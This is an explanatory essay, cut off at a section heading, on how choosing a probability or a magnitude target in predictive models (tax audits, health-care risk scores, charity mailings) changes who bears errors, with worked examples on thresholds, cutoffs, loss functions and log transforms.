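# Predicting Whether Something Happens or How Much Is at Stake: How the Choice of Target Changes Who Bears the Errors

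## What a prediction target is and who bears its errors

Tax agencies, banks, hospitals and online platforms face more cases than their staff can examine, and many of them use predictive models to decide which cases get attention. A predictive model is a statistical procedure, fitted to past cases, that estimates something unknown about a new case. That unknown is the model's target. Developers can often use the same records to predict either whether something happens or how much is at stake when it does. Their choice of target can change which people an organisation selects and which groups bear its mistakes.

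A tax office might have 10,000 returns and enough auditors to check 100 of them. It could choose which to check using a model built from records of past audits, which show how much unpaid tax the auditor found. The office could train the model on either of two targets. A probability target records only whether an event happens, usually whether an amount passes a cutoff. Here the event might be that the taxpayer underreported by more than $200. A magnitude target records the amount itself, or zero when nothing is missing.

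### From target to action

To get from choosing a target to sending someone a letter, developers first label every past case with the target's value in that case. An audit that turned up $3,000 gets the label 1 under the probability target and 3,000 under the magnitude target. An audit that turned up nothing gets 0 under both.

The fitted model then gives each new return a score. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, defines the most natural score as r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average value of the target Y among cases whose known features X match those of the new case. This average is a probability when Y can only be 0 or 1, and an expected dollar amount, including the cases where Y is zero, when Y is a sum of money. The formula is the same for both targets, so a team can switch between them by replacing little more than a column of its training data.

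The office then ranks the returns from the highest score to the lowest and works down the list until it uses up its budget, which is the fixed number of cases or sum of money available for action. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) treats allocating a limited resource by predicted value, up to a cap, as the standard form of the problem. Under a cap, only the order of the scores matters. A return with a score of 0.95 and one with 0.85 are treated the same if both are in the top 100.

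The decision threshold is the score above which the office acts. Decision theory derives it from how bad each kind of mistake is. If acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, the office should act whenever the probability exceeds one half, and if acting wrongly is worse, the threshold should be higher. When the budget covers only 100 audits, the threshold is instead the score of the 100th-highest-scoring return, and hundreds of returns that are more likely than not to be wrong may go unchecked. The decision threshold applies to the scores of new returns and is different from the $200 cutoff, which fixes the labels based on dollars in past audits.

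The last step is action, such as a request for receipts, an interview or a visit. The choice of target can change whom auditors investigate, because a likely small debt may rank above an unlikely large one by probability but below it by expected dollars.

### Three ways to count the burden

A false positive is a case that was acted on but should not have been, and a false negative is a case that was left alone but should have been acted on. Both definitions depend on a standard for when to act. For now, that standard is the $200 cutoff, so a check is a false positive if the taxpayer underreported by $200 or less. Suppose the office's 100 checks come out as follows.

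| | Lower-income filers | Higher-income filers |
|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Returns with $200 or less missing | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Returns checked | 50 | 50 |
| False positives | 12 | 8 |
| False positives per 1,000 compliant filers | 2 | 8 |

Lower-income filers receive 12 of the 20 wrong selections. But this group includes many more compliant people, and a compliant higher-income filer runs four times the risk of a pointless check. Statisticians call this risk the false positive rate, which is the share of cases without the event that the system still selects. Both figures are correct, so people can cite the count to argue that the system burdens the poor or the rate to argue the opposite.

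Neither of them measures how much each mistake hurts. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, a study of audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) note that equal audit rates do not imply equal burdens. They point out that low-income households may be waiting on a refund to pay for rent, car repairs or health care, and that an audit often freezes it. The documents auditors request from these households can also be harder to produce. Audits of richer people, though, can be more involved. Suppose a wrongful audit leaves a lower-income family without its refund for a month, while a higher-income filer loses an afternoon with an accountant. The 12 frozen refunds may well outweigh the 8 lost afternoons, even though each compliant lower-income filer was less likely to be picked.

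Tax agencies tend to track another figure, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end with no substantial change to the tax owed. In the example it is 20 percent, because 20 of the 100 checks found nothing worth collecting. The false positive rate is below 0.3 percent, because it divides the same 20 people by all 7,000 compliant filers instead of by the 100 people the office checked.

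A tight budget makes most false negatives unavoidable. Of the 3,000 returns with more than $200 missing, the office found 80 and missed 2,920, but even a perfect selection would have missed 2,900. The choice of target can hardly change how many people escape a check, though it can greatly change who they are and how much money they keep. If the action is a benefit, such as a place in a medical programme, the harm comes from false negatives and falls on the people the system wrongly passes over.

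Which group ought to carry more of the burden is a question about fairness, so we can't answer it from the counts alone. Most research on fair algorithms has used horizontal equity, the principle of treating like people alike. Public finance also uses vertical equity, which means treating people differently in proportion to relevant differences, such as income. For audits, Black and colleagues turn one version of vertical equity into a testable condition, monotonicity, under which the chance of an audit never falls as income rises. They chose it because random audits show that underreporting becomes more common as income rises, and because the same loss weighs less on people who have more. They also concede that the condition does not rest on a full analysis of welfare, which would have to include deterrence and the costs to taxpayers. In the table, the fourfold gap between compliant filers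 is a clear defect to anyone who wants equal false positive rates, but it may be acceptable to someone who cares about vertical equity, because a wrongful check harms some filers more than others.

### How the target defines the error

These counts all assume the $200 cutoff, but a different target would change which checks count as errors. If the office checks a taxpayer who owes $50, the check is correct when the target is "owes anything" and a false positive when the cutoff is $200. If the target is "owes the most", the check is a mistake as long as 100 other people owe more than $50, which is surely true among 10,000 returns.

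An oracle, an imaginary selector that knows the true outcomes and picks the 100 largest debts, is a useful benchmark for the last of these standards. Suppose each of those debts exceeds $15,000. A list of 100 people who owe $300 each would have a no-change rate of zero, the best possible result, but would share no names with the oracle's list. For every model they test, Black and colleagues report both the no-change rate, with a $200 threshold, and the overlap with an oracle that ranks by true amount.

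No measure is neutral between a model trained to predict probability and one trained to predict amounts. An evaluator who compares them by their no-change rates is judging them by the standard of the probability target, so the model trained on amounts will tend to look worse. Comparing them by dollars recovered tends to favor the model trained on amounts.

Still, these errors are not all equivalent. Auditing someone who owes $300 instead of someone who owes $15,000 loses the office revenue, but auditing someone who owes nothing burdens an innocent person and is a mistake under every version of the target. A magnitude target may or may not be worth the resulting audits of innocent people, but defining "error" only as distance from the oracle hides how many there are.

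### Choosing what to measure

The best-known case of a badly chosen target concerns a different decision. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that US health organisations use to find patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and coordination for people with complex needs. The organisations wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developers trained the system to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year.

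The algorithm predicted cost well, in that Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same. But because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues put the gap at $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the health system they studied automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

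The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Ordinary accuracy checks would hardly have revealed the difference, since each model also predicted the other's outcome reasonably well. Human review did little to correct the original system. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, and 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with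 health.

The hospital had to choose which quantity to predict. Cost and the number of chronic conditions are both amounts, but cost is a poor measure of need. At the tax office, both targets come from the same quantity, the unpaid tax an auditor found, and the developers decide only whether to predict the amount or reduce it to a yes or no. A developer can face both choices at once, as when a hospital predicts whether a patient's costs will exceed $50,000, but each calls for a different remedy. A hospital that discovers that cost misrepresents illness can look for a better measure. A tax office with perfectly accurate audit records would still have to decide whether to look for people who probably owe something or people who may owe a lot.

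### Where targets come from

The wider question of how a vague goal becomes something a model can predict is called problem formulation. Passi and Barocas (2019) brought it to the centre of the debate about fair algorithms in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. They argued that ethical assessments had until then mostly examined the finished model and taken its target for granted.

They list three ways in which the target can produce unfair results, some of which matter more than others to the choice between predicting likelihood and predicting amount. First, the quantity may be spread unevenly across groups. This matters a good deal here, because one group may have many small debts and another a few large ones. Second, some targets are harder to predict for some groups than for others, and it may be possible to predict whether a person owes something but not how much. Third, the target may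 be measured inaccurately, as when police records of arrests stand in for crime. This matters less to the choice, because a debt that auditors fail to find is missing from both sets of labels.

Most of the paper describes six months of fieldwork inside a US technology company, where one of the two authors worked on the data science team. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. These scores came as ranges, and the ranges from different suppliers overlapped. The business analysts then proposed dropping the ranges and predicting only whether a person scored above 500, because market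 research, reinforced by word of mouth, suggested that approval became much more likely above that score.

Here the team replaced a graded quantity with a yes-or-no event, mainly because the event was easier to assemble from the data at hand. Even so, many leads fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddled the cutoff, where the models did little better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas stress that people negotiated each of these steps in good faith, to get around some practical obstacle, and rarely with fairness in mind.

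One company is weak evidence of how developers behave in general, but later interviews suggest a similar pattern. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had arrived at their targets. The interviewees weighed validity, meaning whether the target captures what they care about, against how simple, cheap, portable and predictable it was. They were willing to compromise on validity, but several had firm limits on predictive performance. One used a minimum of 0.7 on a common measure of ranking accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, to decide whether a project should go ahead. A rule like that would favour whichever target is easier to predict, regardless of who bears its errors.

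Precedent also influenced the choice of target. One interviewee, building a model for university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that cutoff for similar models. A student who averaged 2.9 would then get the same label as one who averaged 1.2.

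## Why the two targets select different people

A tax office that ranks returns by the chance of a debt takes no account of how large the debt might be. If it ranks them by expected dollars, both the chance and the size count, and a single multiplication connects the two scores. Let p be the probability that a person with certain features owes anything. Let m be the conditional size, the average debt among people with those features who do owe something. People who owe nothing add zero to the total, so

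expected amount = p × m.

Expected debt is the probability of owing anything times the average debt among those who owe, or E[Y | X = x] = P(Y > 0 | X = x) × E[Y | Y > 0, X = x]. Someone with a 0.9 chance of owing and an average debt of $500 if they owe has an expected debt of $450. For simplicity, the event here is owing any amount, since a cutoff such as $200 would add a small term for debts below it.

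The same calculation works on real records. In June 1997 the Paralyzed Veterans of America, a charity, mailed a fundraising letter to 3.5 million past donors. A data-mining contest, KDD-CUP-98 (1998), later gave entrants records on 191,779 "lapsed" donors, whose last gift was 13 to 24 months old, but included who gave and how much for only about half of them. In that half, 5.1 percent gave, and their gifts averaged $15.62. Multiplying the two gives $0.79, the average gift per letter when the 95 percent who sent nothing count as zeros.

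The probability target ranks people by p and ignores m, so the two rankings can differ only because m varies from person to person. If the charity multiplied every donor's probability by the same $15.62, its scores would be in dollars, but it would still write to the same people. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, a technical report that uses the contest data, warns that probabilities and amounts are in general not independent. A model therefore has to estimate both for each person.

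### When two people trade places

Suppose person A is more likely to owe than person B, so A ranks higher by probability. B ranks higher by expected amount exactly when p_B × m_B > p_A × m_A, or, after dividing,

m_B / m_A > p_A / p_B.

B overtakes A when the ratio of B's conditional size to A's is greater than the ratio of A's probability to B's. If A has a 0.9 chance of owing and B has a 0.6 chance, B moves ahead once the amount B would owe, if B owes anything, is more than one and a half times the same amount for A.

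The two rankings agree completely when conditional size is the same for everyone, because the expected amount is then the probability times a constant. They also agree when people who are more likely to owe would owe at least as much if they did owe. They can agree even when conditional size falls as probability rises, as long as the product of the two keeps rising. But a positive correlation between probability and conditional size across the whole population does not guarantee agreement, because a correlation describes an overall tendency and many pairs of people can still swap places between the rankings.

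When everyone under consideration is fairly likely to owe, differences in the amount owed tend to affect the ranking more than differences in probability, because no probability can exceed 1. Two people with probabilities of 0.8 and 1 differ by a factor of only 1.25, while their debts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Probabilities of rare events can differ much more. A 5 percent chance is fifty times a 0.1 percent chance, so a rare but large loss may still rank below a more common small one. In either case, a change in the ranking affects who is selected only if it moves someone across the budget cutoff.

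KDD-CUP-98 reports that the people most likely to respond to the charity's letters often gave the least, so a model trained on response alone "will most likely net only very low dollar donors". It would rank larger givers at the bottom of the list, and they would probably stop receiving letters. The revenue lost from them could cancel the gain from a better response rate. The organisers released both the yes-or-no response and the dollar amount as labels, but they required predictions in dollars and judged entries on net revenue.

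In *Mining Customer Value*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to people thinking harder before they give a larger sum. They also object to the usual fix, which is to estimate the probability of a response with one model and then multiply it by the amount. That model learns only from how often people respond, and big donors are rare, so it may never pick up the features that distinguish them. Their own method took donation amounts into account while selecting its rules, and it made 41 percent more profit on the contest data than the winning entry. Every entrant had to predict dollars, so that margin doesn't measure the effect of the choice of target.

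### One hundred checks, two lists

Suppose a tax office can check 100 of 200 people. Half are low-stakes, each with a 0.9 chance of owing $500, and half are high-stakes, each with a 0.5 chance of owing $5,000. The office checks the low-stakes group if it predicts whether people owe, but the high-stakes group if it predicts how much they owe, because the high-stakes debts are ten times as large and the low-stakes probabilities are only 1.8 times as high. A false positive is a check on someone who owes nothing.

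| | Probability target | Magnitude target |
|---|---|---|
| Group checked | 100 low-stakes people | 100 high-stakes people |
| Expected amount per person | $450 | $2,500 |
| People found to owe | 90 | 50 |
| False positives | 10 | 50 |
| Tax recovered | $45,000 | $250,000 |

These figures are averages over many repetitions, and they assume the office knows every probability and amount correctly. The two lists have no names in common, even though both models are as accurate as possible. Switching to the magnitude target adds 40 wrong checks and $205,000, or $5,125 for each extra innocent person checked.

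Under the probability target, the office checks every innocent person in the low-stakes group and none in the high-stakes group. Under the magnitude target, it does the reverse. The choice of target also changes which debtors go unchecked. Under the probability target, they are 50 high-stakes debtors who together owe $250,000, and under the magnitude target, they are 90 low-stakes debtors who together owe $45,000.

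The magnitude target produces five times as many false positives, but wrong checks may not all be equally harmful. Suppose a wrong check hurts a low-stakes person five times as much as a high-stakes person, perhaps because it delays a refund needed for rent. Ten wrong checks under the other target then do as much total harm as fifty under the magnitude target, which brings in $205,000 more. If the ratio is higher than five, the magnitude target does better on both harm and revenue. If it is lower, the office has to weigh one against the other. The office can't calculate this ratio from the tax records, because it compares one person's hardship with another's.

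An oracle that knew how much each person owed would choose the 50 high-stakes debtors and any 50 of the 90 low-stakes debtors. It would recover $275,000 and make no wrong checks. Each of the office's lists shares exactly 50 names with the oracle's, so they would score the same on overlap, even though one recovers 91 percent of the oracle's total and the other 16 percent.

The result also depends on the budget being a fixed number of checks. Black and colleagues show that when the budget is a sum of money, the best list ranks people by expected return divided by the cost of checking them. Say the office can check a low-stakes person with a $50 letter, but a high-stakes person needs a $500 visit. The expected return is then $9 per dollar spent on letters and $5 per dollar spent on visits, so the office would select the low-stakes group again even though it was predicting amounts. In this example,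 that happens whenever a visit costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a letter.

### What a cap does

Some errors can't exceed a fixed size. For example, nobody can overclaim a tax credit by more than its legal maximum. If a similar cap limits what the high-stakes people can owe, and nothing else about them changes, their expected debt is half the cap. That is more than the low-stakes group's $450 only if the cap is above $900.

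With a cap of $800, the expected debt in the high-stakes group falls to $400 and the magnitude ranking reverses. Checking the low-stakes group now recovers $45,000, compared with $40,000 from the high-stakes group, and still produces 10 false positives rather than 50. The probability and magnitude targets both select the low-stakes group, so its members bear all the wrong checks whichever target the office uses.

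In general, capping B's debt below p_A × m_A / p_B ranks A above B again. A cap of $500 on everyone would make conditional size identical across the two groups, so the rankings would agree. With a cap between $500 and $900, the sizes would still differ, but by less than the factor of 1.8 between the probabilities, so the rankings would still agree.

So predicting amounts shifts attention towards people who are less likely to owe only when their debts can be much larger. But when a cap applies to only some of the people in the ranking, those whose possible errors all fall under it will tend to rank below people with uncapped debts, however likely they are to have made a mistake.

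### Deciding without a budget

Now suppose the office can check as many people as it likes. It no longer has to rank them against each other and can ask of each one whether a check is likely to do more good than harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the answer from the costs of the possible outcomes. Let c be the cost of a wrong action and m the amount saved by a right one. Checking someone saves m with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

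p × m > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m).

If a wrong check costs $100, the required probability is 100/600, or 17 percent, for a debt of $500, and 100/5,100, or 2 percent, for a debt of $5,000. At those thresholds, the office accepts five wrong checks for every right one when the debt is $500 and fifty when it is $5,000.

Everyone in the 200-person example is well above the threshold. With no limit on the number of checks, the office would check all 200, recover $295,000 and make 60 wrong checks. The two groups compete only because the office cannot check everyone.

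The same costs can improve the ranking when the budget is tight. The expected net gain from a check is p × m − (1 − p) × c, which equals p × (m + c) − c. If c is the same for everyone, the office should rank people by p × (m + c). This ranking is close to the magnitude ranking when c is tiny compared with the debts, and it approaches the probability ranking as c grows. The probability target suits an office that regards the harm of a wrong check as far greater than any sum it could recover. In the example, the preferred list changes when c reaches $5,125, which equals the extra revenue per extra false positive.

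The formula is easy to misuse because c and m are differences between outcomes. Here c is how much worse it is to check an innocent person than to leave them alone, and m is how much better it is to check a debtor than to miss one. Elkan found incoherent costs in a widely used set of German loan records. They were 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for everything else, which means that refusing a bad customer cost less than refusing a good one. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs should be equal.

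A tax office could make a similar mistake with its auditors' wages, which it pays whether a check is right or wrong. When every action costs k, the rule is simpler, p > k / m. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, apply it to the charity, which spent $0.68 on each letter. Someone who would give $5 is worth writing to if the chance of a gift is above 13.6 percent. For someone who would give $50, the chance only has to be above 1.4 percent.

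These rules compare each score with a threshold, so they require more than a correct ranking. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the people who score 10 percent give. On the charity's data, Zadrozny and Elkan found that a standard decision-tree program produced a model that predicted no one would give. It was 95 percent accurate, because 95 percent of people gave nothing, but useless for deciding whom to write to.

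The threshold can also level off above zero as the amount at stake grows. In Elkan's example, a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2 percent of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4 percent, even though a $1,000 payment it refuses might be 95 percent likely to be genuine. But the income lost by refusing a genuine payment also grows with the size of the payment, so the threshold never drops below about 2 percent.

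### Weaker evidence for higher stakes

For the person affected, the threshold is a standard of proof. It sets how strong the evidence must be before the office may act, and it falls as the stakes rise. Ranking by expected dollars has a similar effect under a budget. The office can end up checking people with a 50 percent chance of owing and passing over people with a 90 percent chance, because the expected amount is larger for the first group.

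Legal scholars have argued about this for decades, because they use the same formula to work out how sure a court should be. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) traces the formula to Kaplan's 1967 work. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when guilt is at least 91 percent likely. Jellema then applies the formula to preventive detention, which means confining people for what they might do. When three days' confinement might prevent a murder, and missing the murderer is ten times as bad as confining a harmless person, the threshold is 9 percent. It rises to 91 percent when the state would confine someone for two years to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt.

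The argument for varying the standard is that a fixed one leads to large losses to avoid small harms. If the tax office required a 17 percent probability that someone owed tax before checking anyone, it would ignore a person with a 10 percent chance of owing $5,000, even though checking that person has an expected return of $500 and an expected harm of $90. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, makes a related point about the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The maxim is plausible when the innocent person faces execution for murder, but much less plausible when ten murderers would go free to spare someone a mistaken £100 fine over a chocolate bar.

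The costs in the formula don't have to be financial. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, proposes that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, sets the strength of evidence required by its effect on social welfare, weighing the wrongdoing that a lower standard deters against the harmless activity it discourages. For a tax office, that harmless activity could include claiming a credit, which some people entitled to it may stop doing because they fear an audit.

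Some courts have accepted a sliding scale for arrests and searches. Welty (2011), in *Probable Cause*, describes a line of cases from the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. In one of them, the court agreed that police need more evidence to arrest someone for a less serious crime. Welty found little case law on the question in other lower courts. According to *Crime-Severity Distinctions and the Fourth Amendment*, a law review article that favours considering how serious the crime is, the prevailing US doctrine on searches and seizures makes no such distinction.

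Ross rejects the sliding scale for criminal convictions. Suppose murderers were especially likely to reoffend and long sentences were especially good at deterring murder. Under the formula, courts could then convict people of murder on weaker evidence than they need for petty theft, which Ross considers perverse. Ross would let the standard of proof rise when the punishment is harsher, because a mistake does more harm to an innocent defendant, but would not let it fall because a guilty defendant might be dangerous. A conviction permits the community to blame and punish someone for a particular act, and the risk of future crimes has no bearing on whether that person committed it.

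In the formula, c may change the standard of proof but m may not, though the two often move together. If larger suspected debts bring longer investigations, so that the harm of a wrong check is always a fifth of the amount at stake, the threshold stays at 17 percent for debts of every size. The 2 percent figure came from assuming that a wrong check costs $100 whatever the size of the debt.

Ross's reasoning concerns verdicts, whereas an audit is an inquiry that can end with the office finding nothing wrong. That makes a lower standard easier to defend for audits than for convictions. The distinction is weaker when the inquiry itself causes harm, for instance by freezing a refund, or when it can lead to a penalty without further evidence. Black and colleagues note that the IRS treats a failure to respond to a mail audit as an admission of non-compliance.

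A very low threshold also raises a problem that does not depend on blame. Suppose 3 percent of all people who own a certain kind of business owe $5,000. They all clear the 2 percent threshold before the office looks at what any of them did. Checking 100 of them would recover $15,000 and cause $9,700 of harm to the 97 who owe nothing, so under the formula, the office should check them all. Anyone who thinks an investigation requires a reason specific to the person will find this unacceptable. Raising c would protect the group, but only until the debts grew large enough to outweigh it.

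The threshold also depends on who judges how bad each error is. Jellema reports a study in which Scurich and John asked former patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when they were needed, which gives a threshold of 99 percent under the formula. The typical psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses, which gives a threshold of 12.5 percent. In another study, judges named standards for short-term psychiatric commitment ranging from 1 to 56 percent.

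That spread is a strong argument against letting each decision-maker set the standard, since two people with identical evidence against them could be treated differently. A model avoids this problem by applying the same c to everyone, or at least the same rule for setting it. But whoever chooses c is settling a dispute that patients and doctors could not settle, and the people affected may never learn what value was chosen.

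Jellema discusses a compromise from the legal literature, in which lawmakers set a range within which decision-makers adjust the standard to the stakes. A tax office could do something similar by setting a minimum probability for everyone and ranking those who meet it by expected dollars. In the 200-person example, a minimum of 40 percent would leave the high-stakes list unchanged, while a minimum of 60 percent would remove everyone on it.

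## How labels, cutoffs and loss functions change what is predicted

In the example so far, the tax office knows each person's probability of owing and the likely size of the debt. A real office has to estimate both from past audits, and small technical decisions can change the target without anyone intending it.

### Moving the cutoff

A yes-or-no label records only which side of the cutoff a debt falls on. The office can put the cutoff anywhere, and each position defines a different target. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of owing $500, B has a 0.5 chance of owing $5,000 and C has a 0.1 chance of owing $50,000.

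| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of owing more than $200 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of owing more than $1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of owing more than $10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected amount | $450 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

A ranks first at the lowest cutoff, B at the middle one and C at the highest. The expected amount combines every possible cutoff, because it equals the chance that the debt exceeds t, added up over all dollar amounts t from zero upwards: E[Y] = ∫ P(Y > t) dt. B has a 0.5 chance of exceeding every amount below $5,000, so B's expected amount is 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. None of the three cutoffs gives the same ranking as the expected amount. For example, the $1,000 cutoff puts B above C, and the $10,000 cutoff ties A with B.

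Black and colleagues tried four cutoffs on IRS data, each with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Raising the cutoff from $200 to $1,000 barely changed who would be audited. At $5,000 the audits fell even more heavily on people with lower incomes, and at $10,000 they shifted almost entirely to people with high incomes. An agency that raised its cutoff a little to shift audits toward people with higher incomes could therefore end up auditing more people with lower incomes.

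Revenue rose with each increase in the cutoff, from $3.05 billion at the lowest to $10.1 billion at the highest, while the no-change rate went from 3.5 to 64.1 percent. The 64.1 percent probably includes people who owed thousands of dollars but less than $10,000, because the paper's formula for the no-change rate depends on the cutoff.

The cutoff also affects how fair a model appears to be. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined a data set that more than 300 papers on fair algorithms had used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. In 1994, when the US Census Bureau collected the data, 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women earned less than that. A standard model was more accurate for both groups than for the population as a whole, largely because so few people in either group earned more than the cutoff. The paper recovered the actual incomes and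 moved the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000, which substantially changed both the model's accuracy and the measured gaps between groups.

A cutoff can also completely hide a difference between groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in two groups but more severe in one. The groups look the same if the labels record only whether each person has the disease.

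### Squared errors and heavy tails

Predicting amounts avoids the cutoff but requires choosing a loss function, which defines how bad each error is. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible. The usual choice is squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, while under absolute error it is the median. Someone with a 40 percent chance of owing $5,000 and a 60 percent chance of owing nothing has a mean debt of $2,000 and a median debt of zero. A model trained on absolute error would predict zero for this person, the same as for someone certain to owe nothing.

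The loss function can also change which finished model ranks best. Gneiting simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean, another always forecast 5, and the last always forecast 0.05. The forecaster who chose 0.05 had the lowest absolute error, and the one who chose 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast must specify in advance either the loss function or the quantity they want, such as the mean.

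For an office that wants to predict expected dollars, squared error is the right choice in principle. But it is hard to learn from when the amounts are heavy-tailed, meaning a few are far larger than the rest. Missing a $100,000 debt by a tenth is an error of $10,000, whose square is 100 million. Missing a small debt by $100 adds only 10,000 to the total. The one large miss counts as much as 10,000 small ones, so a handful of cases can determine much of what the model learns. If one dentist in the training data owed $400,000, the model might rank other dentists high because of that one audit.

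Businesses have the same difficulty when they predict how much new customers will spend. Wang, Liu and Miao note in *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (2019) that many customers never return, while a few spend orders of magnitude more than a typical one. Large models usually learn from small batches of examples, and a single big spender in a batch can make training unstable.

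### What a log transform does

Developers often train the model on the logarithm of the amount to shrink the largest values the most. On a base-10 scale, 100 becomes 2 and 1,000 becomes 3. The model then predicts the average logarithm, and developers convert the result back into dollars. Training on logarithms can change which of two cases ranks higher.

Suppose one person will certainly owe $100 and another has an even chance of owing $1 or $1,000. Their average debts are $100 and $500.50, so the second person ranks higher. On a base-10 log scale, the first person's average is 2 and the second's is (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5. Converted back to dollars, these averages are $100 and about $32, so the first person ranks higher.

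The effect is even stronger when some people owe nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so developers often add 1 to every amount first. In the earlier example of 200 people, the low-stakes group had a 0.9 chance of owing $500 and the high-stakes group a 0.5 chance of owing $5,000. A perfect model of log(amount + 1), with its predictions converted back to dollars, would score them at about $268 and $70. On the log scale, the step from nothing to $500 is almost three times as large as the step from $500 to $5,000, so most of the score depends on whether someone owes anything. The office would check the low-stakes group, as it would if it had predicted only whether people owe, and would recover $45,000 instead of $250,000. It would probably believe it was ranking by amount, since its training data and scores were in dollars.

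Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TranSUN*, report that log-transformed targets are common in recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. In their simulations, models trained on log(amount + 1) underestimated the true average by between 2 and 53 percent, depending on how the amounts were distributed. The percentage shortfall varies from person to person, which can change how people are ranked. In examples like those above, it is greatest for people whose outcomes are most uncertain. To correct the underestimate, the researchers train a second part of the model to predict the ratio of the true amount to the converted prediction, then multiply the converted prediction by that ratio. This brought the error below 1 percent in every simulation. Alibaba, where the researchers work, now uses the method on the home page of its Taobao shopping app.

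Teams that use boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, may not need the transform. *The When and How of Target Variable Transformations* (2025) found that boosted trees performed well with untransformed amounts, whereas transforming the target could greatly improve linear models.

### Modelling chance and size separately

Another way to handle many zeros and a long tail is a two-part model, also called a hurdle model. The first part estimates the probability that anything is owed, using every case. The second estimates how much is owed when something is, using only the cases where something was owed. Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected amount.

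Insurers have long done something similar by modeling how often a policyholder will claim (frequency) separately from the average cost of a claim (severity). A driver who makes 0.1 claims a year at an average of $3,000 each has an expected cost of $300 a year. Frequency is a count, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1, but the multiplication is the same. Some retailers also multiply how often a customer buys by the average value of an order. Wang and colleagues warn that frequent buyers may spend less each time, much as the charity's most likely donors give smaller amounts.

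Their own model is a single neural network that predicts both whether a customer will return and how much a returning customer will spend. For each customer, it estimates the probability p of returning, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm of the amount spent if the customer returns. Training uses every customer to fit p, but only those who returned to fit μ and σ. The expected amount is then p × exp(μ + σ²/2). The σ²/2 term, which a plain log transform omits, raises the estimate for customers whose spending is more uncertain.

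This correction is exact only if the amounts follow the assumed bell curve on the log scale. When Yu and colleagues tested the model on eight simulated distributions, its estimates were within 1 percent of the truth on four and off by 13 to 28 percent on the other four. *SHORE* (2025), a paper on predicting what video game players will spend, also objects that the method cannot handle negative values. Tax audits also produce negative values when they find that someone has paid too much.

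The main advantage for an office deciding whom to investigate is that it can see both the probability of a debt and its likely size. An expected debt of $450 could be a 90 percent chance of $500 or a 0.9 percent chance of $50,000. Checking 1,000 people of the first kind would bother about 100 who owe nothing, compared with about 991 of the second kind, for the same expected revenue. The office couldn't see that difference from the expected debt alone, and it couldn't distinguish a $500 debt from a $50,000 one using only the probability.

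However, the estimate of size is based on less data. The charity's model of gift size, for example, would have to learn from the 5 percent of donors who gave.

### Which target is easier to learn

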